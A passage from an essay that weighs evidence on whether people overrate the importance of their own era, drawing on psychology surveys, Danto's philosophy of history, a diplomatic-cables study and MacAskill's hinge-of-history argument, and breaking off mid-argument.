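Surveys have an advantage over famous quotations because they also count the people who disagree. In April 2022 the Pew Research Center asked 10,156 American adults whether they believed "we are living in the end times", and 39% said yes while 58% said no. Among evangelical Protestants, 63% said yes, compared with 27% of Catholics. "End times" is a religious term, so the question measures belief in prophecy at least as much as opinions about the state of the world.

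Someone can believe that the end times have begun without expecting to see the end, so differently worded questions get quite different results. In 2012 the polling company Ipsos surveyed about 16,000 people in 21 countries, and 14% agreed that the world would end in their lifetime. In the United States, 22% agreed.

Complaints about the speed of change are more common. In late 2019, before the pandemic and ChatGPT, the public relations firm Edelman surveyed more than 34,000 people in 28 countries, and 61% said that technology was changing too fast. But someone who dislikes learning to use a new phone every few years could agree without believing that they live at a turning point in history.

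These surveys differed in their questions and respondents, so they cannot show whether the sense of living at a turning point is growing. Large minorities of respondents, and sometimes majorities, did not share that sense.

### Why a collection of quotations is not a base rate

To calculate a base rate, we have to count all the cases, including those in which nobody said anything memorable. Suppose that 1,000 writers a year publish a remark about their own times, and 1% of them call the moment decisive. Over two centuries, that adds up to 2,000 claims of a decisive moment. An anthology could quote a different writer making this claim for every year, even though 99% of writers did not make it.

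The surviving quotations are not a random sample. Li Si's speech comes from a history written about a century later, when everyone knew that Qin had won. Advisers at the losing courts may have urged their kings just as eagerly, but historians had less reason to record it. Miller is famous because his prediction failed so publicly. People can therefore find examples to support either view of AI, citing figures like Li Si if they think it is a turning point and figures like Miller if they doubt it.

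People describe turning points in different words, so searching old texts for a phrase would not solve the problem. When the Massachusetts Gazette reprinted part of John Adams's preface in April 1787, it recommended the passage to readers at "this important crisis of our publick affairs". A search for "turning point" would miss this example, and a search for "crisis" would also return thousands of complaints about bad harvests and unpaid debts.

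A proper count would start with a random sample of years and of writings from each. Researchers would decide beforehand what counts as claiming to live at a turning point and how to judge whether the claim was right. They could then estimate how often people make such claims and how often they are right. They would also need to look for turning points that nobody announced. Most people who lived before 1800 left no writing, so even a careful count would mainly describe the literate.

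Nobody has counted how often people have believed this, so people who need the number have to assume one. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), MacAskill supposes that people in just one of the last hundred centuries would have had strong-seeming evidence that theirs was the most influential time. That gives such evidence a 1% chance of appearing at an ordinary time. He calls the assumption conservative and lists many other candidates, including the lifetimes of Buddha and Mohammed, the Reformation and the two world wars. If the right number were ten centuries in a hundred, the same evidence would be only a tenth as strong. But MacAskill is guessing what people would have concluded "had they thought about it", not reporting what they believed.

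## Why does the present tend to feel decisive?

In 1974 the sociologist Jib Fowles coined the word *chronocentrism* for the belief that "one's own times are paramount" and other periods matter far less. Tom Standage took up the idea in *The Victorian Internet*, a 1998 book about the telegraph. He called it "the egotism that one's own generation is poised on the very cusp of history" (quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Chronocentrism*). Standage thought the telegraph had changed communication more than the internet did, so people in the 1990s who considered the internet unprecedented were a good example of chronocentrism.

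Few studies seem to have tested directly whether people overrate the importance of their own time. A proper test would require asking people in many periods how important their time was and comparing their answers with each period's actual importance. But there is no agreed measure of a period's importance, and opinion surveys go back less than a century.

Liu (2009) comes fairly close to testing whether people overrate their own time. University students in 12 countries named the events and people they considered most important in world history, and 72% of the events and 78% of the people came from the last hundred years. Some tilt towards recent events is reasonable. A century is only about 2% of the time since writing began, but roughly a tenth of all the people ever born were born in the last one, and most of the modern rise in incomes happened in it. The students named the Second World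 War most often, and it ended some forty years before most of them were born, so if they overrated any period, it was their grandparents' time.

People overrate the importance of their own countries. *Why do we overestimate the importance of the country we live in* (Warren, 2020) describes a study that asked people in 35 countries what share of world history their nation was responsible for. The average British answer was 55% and the average Russian answer was 61%, which together exceed 100%. Even the Swiss answer was 11%. People know much more about their own country than about others. A similar imbalance in their knowledge of different periods could make their own decades seem more important, but the study did not ask anyone to compare periods.

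### Expecting no further change

Writers on chronocentrism often cite an experiment about personal change. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) studied more than 19,000 adults. In the first study, 7,519 people recruited through a television programme's website rated their own personalities. The researchers then randomly assigned them to answer either as they would have ten years earlier or as they expected to in ten years' time. They compared the predictions of 18-year-olds with the memories of 28-year-olds, and so on up to age 68, so both groups were describing the same decade of life. At every age, people looking ahead expected less change than people ten years older remembered.

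The same thing happened with values, and with preferences such as a favourite food or hobby. In a smaller study, people said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years. Others said they would pay only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago in the coming week.

The gap could come from faulty memories as well as faulty predictions. To check, Quoidbach and colleagues used a separate survey that had tested the personalities of 3,808 Americans twice, about ten years apart. On a measure where 1 means no change, the two real tests scored 0.52. Present and remembered personalities scored 0.51, while present and predicted personalities scored 0.65, so the predictions looked wrong. But two tests taken years apart also differ by chance, for instance because of the person's mood on the day, so this check overstates real change.

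Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) give firmer support in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*. They asked 887 Americans how much various characteristics change over a lifetime, and respondents rated personality traits among those that change least. But in long-running surveys of 166,971 people in four countries, those traits changed about as much as income, health and life satisfaction, and often more.

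Quoidbach and colleagues found that participants underestimated how much they would change in the future, and wrote that people seem to regard the present as "a watershed moment". Bellemare (2013) read too much into this result by presenting it as strong evidence of chronocentrism, because the participants were describing themselves and not their times. If people made the same mistake about history, they would believe, like Fukuyama, that the great changes were nearly over, and would not expect a singularity.

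Researchers dispute the size of the illusion even for personal change. *Is there an ‘end of history illusion’ for life satisfaction* (Harris and Busseri, 2019) used a survey that interviewed the same American adults three times, about nine years apart. According to *Life satisfaction and the ‘end of history illusion’* (Busseri and Harris, 2020), 36% of people had expected too little change in their life satisfaction, 38% were accurate and 26% had expected too much. *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2020) analysed the same survey and concluded that people systematically expect too little change.

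The two teams measured different things. Suppose two people each expect their satisfaction to rise by 1 point, but one person's rises by 2 and the other's falls by 2. Both changed more than they expected, but they also expected too much improvement, because their average gain was zero instead of 1. When Busseri and Harris ignored direction, they too found that people changed more than they had predicted. The actual change was 0.97 points on a scale from 0 to 10 and the predicted change was 0.82, which is not a large error for a forecast about the next decade.

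The illusion also varies between cultures. In *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change*, Guo and Spina (2019) gave a personality test with a seven-point scale to 76 British students and 99 students in Macau. The British students remembered changing by 1.75 points over the past ten years and expected to change by 1.05 over the next ten. The figures in Macau were 1.20 and 1.17.

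Most of these students were about 20, so they were comparing themselves with children, and people probably do change more between 10 and 20 than between 20 and 30. *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits* finds that young adults' answers about openness and extraversion match the measured trends for their age. But age can't explain why the students in Macau showed no gap. Guo and Spina attribute the difference to Chinese participants feeling closer to the past. *We think we've changed more in the past than we will change* (Young, 2021) describes a larger comparison of middle-aged people, in which Japanese participants did show the illusion, but less strongly than Americans.

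### The events of one's youth

The psychologists Jonathan Koppel and Dorthe Berntsen asked 200 Americans to imagine a typical infant and guess how old that person would be during the public event they would consider the most important of their lifetime. About 80% chose an age between 11 and 30, according to The New Republic, although those twenty years are only about a quarter of a normal life.

Events might make a deeper impression on young people. Koppel and Berntsen therefore asked another 198 people how old an infant would be when the most important public event of their lifetime happened, whatever the infant thought of it. *Introducing the Youth Bias* (Jarrett, 2014) reports that the answers again clustered between 11 and 30. Koppel and Berntsen called this a *youth bias* because a war is as likely to start when someone is 60 as when they are 20.

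Janssen (2015), in *Also no support for the youth bias*, objects that the participants may have drawn on their own memories of public events. He also thinks the second experiment was too small to show that younger and older people share the expectation. In his own study, people expected more important events in the first ten years of life than between the ages of 11 and 30. Koppel (2020), in *The Cultural, Conceptual, and Methodological Robustness of the Youth Bias*, maintains that the bias appears across cultures and methods.

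If Koppel is right, the bias would make the present feel decisive only to the young. A 60-year-old with the same bias would think the decisive event happened about forty years ago. This might help explain why generations disagree about which decade changed everything, but not why people of all ages choose the current one.

### A decline that begins at one's own birth

A belief in moral decline is closer to a sense of living at a turning point. *The illusion of moral decline* (Mastroianni and Gilbert, 2023) collects 177 survey questions about whether people were becoming less moral, answered by a total of 220,772 Americans between 1949 and 2019. On 84% of the questions, most respondents said yes, and the proportion saying so barely changed in seventy years. Surveys in 59 other countries gave much the same result.

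However, people's reports of how others currently behave did not get worse. The two psychologists found 107 such survey questions, which about 4.5 million people answered between 1965 and 2020. The year of the survey explained less than 0.3% of the variation in the answers. Most of the questions were about specific acts, such as letting a stranger go ahead in a queue, so the answers depended less on words like "moral", whose meaning can change.

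In the last study, 387 Americans used a scale from 1 to 7 to rate how kind, honest, nice and good people were at different dates.

| Date | Average rating |
|---|---|
| 40 years before the participant's birth | 5.05 |
| 20 years before the participant's birth | 5.14 |
| Year of the participant's birth | 5.13 |
| Year the participant turned 20 | 4.96 |
| 2021 | 4.27 |

Transparent Replications' *Report #10* (2024) repeated this study and confirmed its main findings. Participants perceived no change until about the time they were born. Someone born in 1950 and someone born in 1990 would therefore date the start of the change forty years apart, and they can't both be right. The perceived lack of change before birth may mean little, since people who know nothing about manners in 1930 or 1950 have no reason to rate the two years differently.

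Mastroianni and Gilbert attribute the belief that morals are declining to two tendencies. People pay more attention to bad behaviour than to good, which makes the present look bad, and their unpleasant memories fade faster than pleasant ones, which makes the past look good. If this explanation is correct, the illusion should be weaker when people judge those they know well, and the psychologists found that it was, though they accept that other causes could produce the same results. The belief is also narrower than chronocentrism, because someone can think that morals are getting steadily worse without thinking that history depends on the present decade.

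Adults have similar beliefs about children. In *Kids these days*, Protzko and Schooler (2019) found that American adults thought children respected their elders less and enjoyed reading less than children used to. On average, they did not think children had become less intelligent, but participants with larger vocabularies tended to think so. Well-read participants were especially sure that children enjoyed reading less.

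To find out why, the researchers tested 1,500 adults on how many authors they recognised, then randomly told each of them that they had scored in the top or the bottom 15%. Those who were told they had done badly recalled less enjoyment of reading in childhood, and this made them slightly less critical of children today. Adults apparently fill gaps in their memory of childhood with what they believe about themselves now. The effect was small, so this is at most part of the explanation.

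In another of these studies, participants thought that adults enjoyed reading as much as adults used to, but that something had gone wrong with today's children in particular. They did see the present as a break from the past, rather than as another step in a long decline. The belief also grows with age. *Who Denigrates Today's Youth* (Protzko and Schooler, 2022) found that older adults judged today's children more harshly on nearly all of ten traits.

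New technology worries people in a similar way. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* reports that people who had not grown up with a technology or social change were 56% more likely to think it corrupts the young. The gap was modest for social media, which 74% of American adults thought corrupting, compared with 66% of those who had grown up with it. No adult grew up with AI chatbots, so this kind of bias would affect almost everyone's view of them. But people can fear a technology's effect on the young without thinking it historically important, and they may see cars and jazz as harmless because they now know how those turned out.

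Some evidence also suggests that people overestimate how fast society changes. Adam Mastroianni's *You're probably wrong about how things have changed*, published in Experimental History, describes research with Jason Dana in which 943 Americans estimated how public opinion had moved on 51 questions, such as whether people would vote for a woman as president. The average guess exaggerated the change on 57% of the questions, understated it on 20%, and got the direction wrong on another 20%. However, the researchers chose the topics by asking other people to name issues on which opinion had changed. Such a list favours issues where people believe the change was large, so it should produce more overestimates than a random list would.

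### Causes that involve no mistake

People could see the present as dramatic even if their memories and judgement were perfect, because journalists select unusual events to report. Suppose each of 200 countries has a severe flood once a century, on average. A worldwide news service can then report about two a year. If it also covers 24 other kinds of event that are equally rare, such as storms, bank failures and election upsets, it can report about fifty events a year, or nearly one a week. Someone who heard only about their own country would learn of about one every four years, even though the world would be the same and every report accurate in both cases.

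Writers gain from calling the moment decisive, because a book claiming that something has ended is easier to sell than one claiming that it has changed somewhat. *Did History End* (2014) lists sixteen things that books and articles since 1989 had prominently declared to be at an end, including nature, faith, poverty, reason, men, war, power and sex. It also quotes an explanation of the appeal: "saying it is the end of something gives you that aha moment".

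Politicians and campaigners have similar reasons to describe the present as decisive. In 2015, 76% of Americans agreed that their government should give high priority to addressing the country's moral breakdown, and Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest that leaders who promise to stop such a decline may be unusually attractive to voters. A charity that admits its cause can wait ten years gives donors a reason to delay their donations. A company with a new technology will attract customers and investors faster if they fear being left behind.

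Some people gain from saying that the present is ordinary. A company that wants to avoid regulation does better if lawmakers think its product is nothing new, and an official who would have to pay for emergency preparations may prefer to believe that there is no emergency. A speaker's interest in a claim is a good reason to look for independent evidence, but it does not show whether the claim is true.

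People also concentrate on the present because it is the only time they can act. A voter can't take part in the election of 1860 or 2100, so it makes sense to treat the next election as the one that matters, even if it is no more important than the last fifty.

### How every generation can be right

If change keeps accelerating, people in 1880, 1910 and 1970 can all say without exaggeration that it has never been so fast. In this invented example, some measure of technology starts at 100 and its growth rate doubles with each generation until the fifth.

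| Generation | Level at the start | Growth over the generation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Second | 110 | 20% | 22 |
| Third | 132 | 40% | 53 |
| Fourth | 185 | 80% | 148 |
| Fifth | 333 | 30% | 100 |

Each of the first four generations grows faster than any before it, and says so. A critic in the fourth could quote the first three and joke that people always say this, but the fourth generation's claim would still be true. The fifth generation might repeat the claim out of habit, and it would be wrong if it grew no faster than the fourth.

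Acceleration isn't even necessary if people are thinking of absolute gains, since those get larger every generation under steady percentage growth too.

The growth rate of world population rose, with interruptions, from about 1700 until the 1960s, so people in most of those generations could truthfully have said that humanity had never grown so fast. Nobody has been able to say so since. Similarly, the claim that American productivity was growing at a record percentage rate would have been wrong in 1990, though it had been reasonable a few decades earlier. A claim of record growth has to be checked separately for each measure and each date.

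This argument supports only comparisons with the past. "The fastest so far" can be true of many generations in a row, but "the fastest there will ever be" can be true of only one. Likewise, if each new technology gives people more power over the future than the last one did, each generation may be right that more depends on it than on any earlier generation, but at most one can be the most pivotal of all.

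### How much the feeling counts as evidence

Explaining why people hold a belief doesn't show that the belief is false. Someone who is afraid of flying may be on a plane that really is about to crash. But the explanation does change how much anyone can learn from the feeling. Mastroianni made this point about moral decline when he told the Star Tribune, in *We really aren't losing our morals, researchers say*, that feeling as if you know something is not good evidence that you do.

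How much the feeling changes the probability that a period is a turning point depends on how often people have it in ordinary times. Suppose that 10 of 300 periods are turning points, and that people in 9 of those 10 feel they are living through one. If people have the same feeling in only 29 of the 290 ordinary periods, then 9 of the 38 periods with the feeling are turning points. The feeling would then be worth taking seriously, since it raises the probability from 3% to 24%. If people have it in 174 of the ordinary periods, the probability rises only to 5%. If they have it in 261, the same nine in ten as for turning points, the probability stays at 3% and the feeling is worthless as evidence.

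Even in that last case, the probability does not drop below 3%. This matters for an argument by the writer Freddie deBoer, who points out in *The Temporal Copernican Principle* that one lifetime is a tiny part of human history, and asks whether we shouldn't be even more sceptical because our psychology makes us overestimate our own time. He is right to distrust confidence that rests on the feeling that the present is decisive. But someone who starts from the low base rate should not lower it further because of this bias, which only removes a reason to raise it. The bias also doesn't change growth rates or AI systems' test results, though it may well influence which of them people discuss.

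## Can people recognise a turning point while they live through it?

People have recognised some turning points within days, overlooked others for decades (*misses*), and announced many that never came (*false alarms*). The philosopher Arthur Danto argued that nobody can know an event's historical significance when it happens. A study of nearly two million diplomatic cables supports a weaker conclusion, that contemporaries judge significance far better than chance but are still wrong most of the time.

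### Danto's ideal chronicler

In *Analytical Philosophy of History* (1965), Danto imagined an Ideal Chronicler who knows everything as it happens, including people's thoughts, and writes it all down. Even the Chronicler could not have written in 1618 that the Thirty Years War had begun, because nobody knew how long the war would last. The Chronicler could also have recorded Isaac Newton's birth on the day it happened, but not its importance to history.

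Danto's argument has four steps:

1. To state an event's historical significance is to relate it to later events.
2. Such a statement is true only if those later events happen.
3. Nobody can know what will happen later, even if they know everything that has happened so far.
4. Therefore nobody can know an event's historical significance when it happens.

Danto used the term *narrative sentence* for a sentence that describes one event by referring to a later one. One of his examples, which van den Akker discusses in *Knowledge and Narrative* (2025), describes a man as planting a prize-winning rose. Someone watching him plant it can't know that it will win a prize. Historical significance also depends on which later events historians care about, and their interests change.

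The third step is the most doubtful. One of Danto's arguments for it is that statements about the future are not yet true, so nobody can know them. Haddock replies in *Danto's Dialectic* (2008) that someone who said in December 1980 that Argentina would invade the Falkland Islands could have meant that an invasion takes place after that date. On this reading, the statement was already true, although nobody could check it until 1982.

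Danto's other argument is that people who knew the future could change it. For example, a king who learned that his quarrel would start a thirty-year war could make peace after ten years. Haddock accepts that this rules out knowledge of the future, but only for events that people could easily prevent or bring about. He concludes that Danto showed that knowledge of the future has limits, not that it is impossible.

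Even if Danto's argument works, it shows only that people can't know they are living through a turning point. A gardener who has won nine of the last ten shows can't know that this year's rose will win, but has good reason to expect it. People deciding how to respond to a possible turning point rarely need certainty, so they can accept Danto's conclusion and still ask how likely it is that they are in one.

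Virmajoki (2025) objects in *Defeating the Ideal Chronicler* that Danto confuses the properties of events with the relations between them. A woman becomes a grandmother when her daughter has a child, even if she is asleep in another country and nothing about her has changed. Similarly, the start of a war gains a relation to its end when the war ends. If historical significance is a relation of this kind, that would explain why people can't observe it before the later event happens.

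*What did Danto show?* accepts Danto's argument but considers it of negligible practical importance because everyone already knows that some explanations have to wait. The paper adds that people can also misjudge events because they lack the necessary concepts. In 1831, Charles Darwin and the geologist Adam Sedgwick spent hours examining rocks in a Welsh valley without noticing that a glacier had shaped it. Scratched rocks and stranded boulders were all around them, but they were looking for fossils. Someone with the right idea could have seen what they missed without knowing anything about the future.

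### Two million diplomatic cables

*Predicting history* (Risi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) tested how well people judge significance at the time, using 1,952,029 cables that American diplomats and officials sent between 1973 and 1979. Decades later, government historians chose 1,723 of these, or 0.09%, for the official record of American foreign policy. The researchers counted those cables as historically important and checked whether they had seemed important when sent.

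Nobody in the 1970s had rated the cables for historical importance, so the researchers estimated how important each had seemed from its labels. They gave 22 labels positive or negative weights and added up the weights for each cable. A cable scored higher if its author had marked it as secret or for the attention of the president or secretary of state, and lower if it was marked as routine.

The scores were informative. Eight of the ten highest-scoring cables concerned major events of the period, such as the Iranian Revolution and the Vietnamese invasion of Cambodia. In a sample with equal numbers of selected and unselected cables, the correlation between a cable's score and its chance of selection was 0.89, where 1 is a perfect match. In the full collection, which had 1,132 unselected cables for every selected one, the correlation fell to 0.45.

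The researchers then built a machine-learning model to stand in for Danto's Chronicler. They trained it on the text and labels of the 1973–1978 cables to recognise the kinds that historians had later selected. They tested it on 321,654 cables from 1979, of which historians had selected 168. For both the model and the importance scores, they flagged every cable above a cut-off as historic.

| Result for the 1979 cables | Importance as seen at the time | Machine-learning model |
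|---|---|---|
| Hits (flagged and later selected) | 17 | 27 |
| False alarms (flagged but not selected) | 753 | 173 |
| Misses (selected but not flagged) | 151 | 141 |
| Correctly left unflagged | 320,733 | 321,313 |
| Share of flagged cables that were selected | 2.2% | 13.5% |
| Share of selected cables that were flagged | 10% | 16% |

Of 321,654 cables, 168 made it into the official record, or about one in 1,900. Of the 770 that had seemed most important at the time, 17 were included, or one in 45. A cable that seemed important was therefore about 42 times as likely as the average cable to be included. But 98% of the cables that seemed important were left out, and nine out of ten of those that historians later chose had not stood out at the time. The cables the model picked were about 260 times as likely as the average cable to be included, but 86.5% of them were still left out.

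Most of the alarms were false because historic cables are rare. The scores flagged 10% of the historic cables and only one in 427 of the others. If the 168 historic cables had been mixed with 168 others, the same cut-off would have produced 17 hits and, on average, less than one false alarm. Alarms based on the same judgement can therefore be almost always right or almost always wrong, depending on how common important events are.

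The results also depend on the cut-off, since a higher one gives fewer false alarms but more misses. Risi and colleagues chose the cut-offs that best balanced the two kinds of error, which they could do only because they knew which cables historians had selected. Scientific American's *Automating History's First Draft* (2019) describes a version of the model tuned to miss less, which kept 80% of the historic cables while discarding 96% of the total. Applied to the 1979 cables, that version would leave about 12,900 to read, of which one in 96 would be historic.

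Matthew Connelly, the historian on the team, told Scientific American that the false alarms reflect "a kind of narcissism of the present". The figures don't clearly show this, because the balance between false alarms and misses depends on the cut-off. The labels also had practical purposes. Nearly all the worst false alarms were secret cables, and the top two reported sensitive contacts with foreign leaders. A diplomat might mark such a cable as secret to protect the people in it, without expecting it to matter to historians.

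The scores and the model mostly identified different cables. Only three of the 17 historic cables identified by the scores were also among the model's 27, so together they identified 41 of the 168. The model gave more weight to a cable's subject and ranked one on Saddam Hussein's hold on power in Iraq very highly, although its author had not marked it as urgent. It ranked an unclassified administrative cable about the State Department's policy of not hiring gay people among the lowest. Historians included that cable because they now see it as part of the history of gay rights.

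### What the cables leave open

Some of the false alarms may have been correct. Historians do not print every cable about the same negotiation, so a flagged cable may have concerned an important event even if they printed a different cable about it. Risi and colleagues read all 200 cables that the model had flagged and found that 83 of the 173 false alarms dealt with the same subjects as its hits. Counting those as correct would raise the share of correct alarms from 13.5% to 55%. The researchers did not check the contemporary scores in the same way, so the 2.2% figure may also be too low.

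Inclusion in an official record of foreign policy is also an imperfect measure of importance. A few historians chose what to include, as the sociologist Emily Erikson pointed out to Scientific American, and another group might have chosen differently. Their subject was diplomacy, so they had little reason to include an invention or a change in family life, however much it mattered. They also worked only a few decades after the events, which is too soon to know the long-run effects.

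The most important limitation is that the study looked at individual cables, not whole eras. The official record contains about one cable in 1,100, but nobody knows what share of decades or centuries are turning points. If that share is much higher, alarms about whole periods could be right more often than alarms about cables. They could also be right less often, because judging an era involves predicting a longer future and there are few past cases to learn from. The study shows that rare events produce many false alarms even when people's judgement is fairly good, but its 2.2% figure is not the probability that any particular claim about the present is true.

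An earlier project, History Lab's *Machine Made History*, compared events instead of single cables. Researchers at Columbia University looked for bursts in American diplomatic traffic from 1973 to 1977, then asked the historian Daniel Sargent to rank the period's main events before he saw their results. His top ten and theirs both included the October 1973 war in the Middle East, the Panama Canal treaties and President Carter's human rights policy.

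People at the time seem to have missed the importance of some events. Sargent ranked the struggle for power after Mao Zedong's death seventh, although Americans had barely noticed it at the time. He ranked the 1975 Helsinki agreement on European security sixth because it helped bring the language of human rights to the communist countries of Eastern Europe, but many people had reviled it when it was signed.

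The fall of South Vietnam produced the fourth-largest burst once the researchers had removed two caused by office routine. Sargent ranked it only 31st out of 49 because he saw it as the end of a conflict whose result was already certain, though he did not think the diplomats had misread what was happening. A historian more interested in Vietnam than in American foreign policy might have put it first. An apparent false alarm can therefore be a disagreement about what makes an event significant.

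### Rome, England and Hiroshima

In 476, an officer named Odoacer led a rebellion of troops in Italy and deposed the young western emperor, Romulus Augustulus. Textbooks often treat this as the end of the western Roman Empire, but Croke (1983), in *A.D. 476*, found no western contemporary who commented on its significance. The historian Arnaldo Momigliano called it "the noiseless fall of an empire" (quoted in *Decline and Fall of Rome*, 2012). The first clear statement that the western empire had ended in 476 comes from a chronicle written in Constantinople more than forty years later.

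People in 476 had good reason not to make much of Romulus's deposition. He was the ninth western emperor in 21 years, and the throne had been empty several times. After one emperor died in 465, nearly a year and a half passed before the next took office. Anyone who expected that gap to be temporary was right, and it was just as reasonable to expect the same in 476, especially as a previous emperor, Julius Nepos, still claimed the throne from across the Adriatic. The deposition came to mark the end of the western emperors only because nobody later restored the line, which fits Danto's argument well.

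Croke calls the fall of Rome in 476 a manufactured turning point, so people who didn't notice it at the time may not have missed much. They had certainly noticed the decline. The historian Ammianus wrote in the fourth century that Rome was sliding into old age. According to Niccolai in *Why Did Rome Fall?*, anyone who announced in 476 that the Roman Empire had ended would have been ridiculed in Constantinople, where a Roman emperor still ruled.

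The Goths' sack of Rome in 410, the first by an enemy in 800 years, had caused much more alarm. Saint Jerome wrote that sobs choked his words as he dictated. Antigone's *When Did the Roman Empire Fall?* (2024) quotes his lament that the city which had taken the whole world "was itself taken". The sack was an accurate sign of where the empire was heading, but a false alarm if taken to mean that the western empire had already fallen, because emperors ruled there for another 66 years. William Miller's prediction that Christ would return in 1844 is a clearer false alarm because it named a date.

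The Industrial Revolution is a better example of an unrecognised turning point than the events of 476, because its importance is not in doubt. Wrigley writes in *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution* (2010) that an ordinary English person in the 1790s knew that France was having a revolution, but would have been astonished to hear that England was going through one that later generations would consider more important.

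The leading economists of the time, Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo, also failed to notice the Industrial Revolution, and argued that nothing like it could happen. They reasoned that production needs labour, capital and land, and that only the supply of land is fixed. Wool required pasture, and smelting iron required wood from forests, so every growing industry competed with food for the same land. As an economy grew, farmers would have to use poorer soil or work existing fields harder. Each extra worker would then add less output, so profits would fall and growth would eventually stop.

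This was a good account of every economy before their time. Wrigley thinks it failed because coal provided heat without taking up farmland or forest, so industry could expand far beyond what plants could supply. English people had burned coal for centuries, so the economists had the basic facts. Like Darwin in the Welsh valley, they were using a theory that gave them no reason to look for what turned out to matter. Even someone who had noticed that growth was faster would have had to predict that it would continue, unlike all earlier growth, to recognise the turning point.

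Americans recognised the importance of the atomic bomb almost at once, because the destruction of Hiroshima had already shown what a single bomb could do. Risi and colleagues give the fall of the Berlin Wall and the moon landing as other events that people immediately considered historic and still do. The moon landing shows that an event can remain famous without being a turning point, since it is much harder to say how later history would have differed without it.

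These cases suggest that people recognise sudden events more easily than slow changes, especially when the main consequence is immediately visible. But the cases, like famous quotations about turning points, are not a random sample, so they can't show how often contemporaries are right.

### Testing the historians

Judging whether contemporaries were right means relying on historians, whose own judgement is rarely tested. Historians know how events turned out, which can lead to *hindsight bias*, the tendency to think afterwards that an outcome was more predictable than it was. Someone who knows about the factories of 1850 may find it obvious what Adam Smith should have noticed in 1776.

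Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting the Past*, suggest that historians should practise *retrodiction*, which means predicting what unseen records will show before reading them. For example, one historian concluded that Britain and the United States had effectively settled their dispute over British debts from the First World War in 1940. Records found later showed that the debts kept causing diplomatic tension for decades. If historians stated such conclusions as explicit predictions, others could check them and learn which kinds of reasoning work.

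Gill and colleagues describe four ways to test historians' predictions about records they haven't seen. Historians could add predictions to their articles or register them publicly before visiting an archive. They could also look for predictions in older books and compare them with records that have since become available. The most informative method would be a tournament, in which organisers who had seen newly released documents asked many historians to predict their contents and say how confident they were. Historians who were 80% sure of each of ten answers should get about eight right.

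No such tournament has reported results, so the best evidence comes from forecasts about the future. Philip Tetlock, who co-wrote the paper, collected nearly 30,000 forecasts from experts in the 1980s and 1990s. Experts who explained everything with one big idea did no better than random guessing, while those who drew on many ideas showed modest foresight. Social scientists who forecast trends such as depression and political polarisation during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic were no more accurate than average Americans. Historians might judge the past more accurately, since they already know much of the surrounding story, but nobody has shown that they do.

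Retrodiction can test claims about facts and causes more easily than claims about significance. No archival document shows whether the October 1973 war mattered more than the fall of South Vietnam, but judgements of significance often depend on claims that documents can support or undermine. Sargent ranked the fall of South Vietnam low partly because he thought the outcome was already certain, and Vietnamese records might show that leaders on both sides still thought either side could win.

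Risi and colleagues describe a more direct test of whether people can recognise historic events. Trained experts would rate the importance of every event, even those that seemed trivial, as it happened, and a second team would rate the same events decades later by the same rules. If experts began rating events now, the first useful comparison would come around 2050.

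## How improbable is it that ours is the most influential time?

Historians may need decades to judge a period, but people have to decide now where to put their money and effort. Several philosophers have therefore tried to estimate how likely the present is to be the most influential time there will ever be. Before they consider evidence about particular dangers, their estimates range from less than 1 in 100 million to about 1 in 20.

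### Parfit's claim

Derek Parfit, a British moral philosopher, wrote in 1984 that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history. In 2011 he wrote that "we live during the hinge of history", and that humanity would survive its most dangerous and decisive period if it acted wisely for a few centuries. In a 2015 talk he added that there may be no other intelligent life in the observable universe. If so, people alive now could begin a civilisation that fills the galaxy for billions of years, or destroy the only chance of one. MacAskill, who collected these remarks, notes that Parfit made the claim in his books without arguing for it.

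Two pictures of history could support Parfit's claim. The first is a *time of perils*, the astronomer Carl Sagan's phrase for a period when a species has the power to destroy itself but not yet the wisdom to handle that power. The dangerous period began with nuclear weapons, and engineered diseases may make it worse. Within a few centuries, people bring the dangers under control, spread to other planets or die out.

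The second picture is *value lock-in*, in which some technology lets whoever controls it make their values permanent. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on the risks of advanced AI, expect that technology to be an AI far more capable than all of humanity. Its goals, or those of the people who controlled it, would then determine everything that followed.

In the first picture, the danger has to be temporary. If the risk of extinction stays at 10% per century forever, humanity can expect to last about ten more centuries, so removing this century's risk adds only about one century to the expected future. If the risk instead drops to almost nothing after this century, and humanity then lasts a million centuries, removing this century's risk adds 100,000 centuries. People must also be able to reduce the risk, because otherwise it gives them no influence.

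### What "influential" means

MacAskill measures how *influential* a time is by how much expected good a person can do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time, rather than investing it. Expected good is the average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. He counts both putting money in a fund and recruiting other altruists as investing.

A time can be pivotal without being influential. A hunter-gatherer might have made a choice that decided the whole future of humanity, with no way of knowing it, and so could have used that moment to do good only by luck. Influence, as defined here, also depends on what one person can achieve rather than on how much happens. More may have depended on the twentieth century than on the seventeenth, but far fewer people were alive in the seventeenth, so a single altruist might have been able to do more then.

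MacAskill chose this definition because it helps in deciding whether to spend money now or invest it for later. At 5% a year after inflation, money grows 17,000-fold in 200 years. If investments grow one percentage point a year faster than the world economy, the money's share of that economy also grows sevenfold. Someone who cares about the next billion years loses little by waiting two centuries, so they have a reason to invest unless today's opportunities are much better than later ones.

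The version of the hinge of history hypothesis he tests is therefore demanding. For it to be true, people alive now must be among the very most influential, say the top million, out of an astronomical number who will ever live.

### One in a hundred million

MacAskill's first argument against the hypothesis relies on the *self-sampling assumption*, the rule that people should reason as if they were chosen at random from all observers of their kind. If *m* out of *n* people have some property, the prior probability of having it is *m*/*n*. Someone in Scotland who knows nothing about their own sense of humour should therefore put the chance of being one of the country's 100 funniest people at 100 in 5.4 million.

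The future could contain far more people than the past. Earth should stay habitable for roughly a billion years, or ten million centuries. Even with only a billion people per century, that makes 10,000 trillion people, and settling other stars would add vastly more. If we assume just a hundred trillion, the chance of being among the million most influential is

10⁶ / 10¹⁴ = 1 / 10⁸

or one in a hundred million, about the chance of winning a lottery.

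Strong evidence can overcome a low prior. The *Bayes factor* measures the strength of evidence by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the prior odds by this factor gives the new odds. A factor of ten million turns odds of 1 to 100 million into odds of 1 to 10, which is a probability of about 9%.

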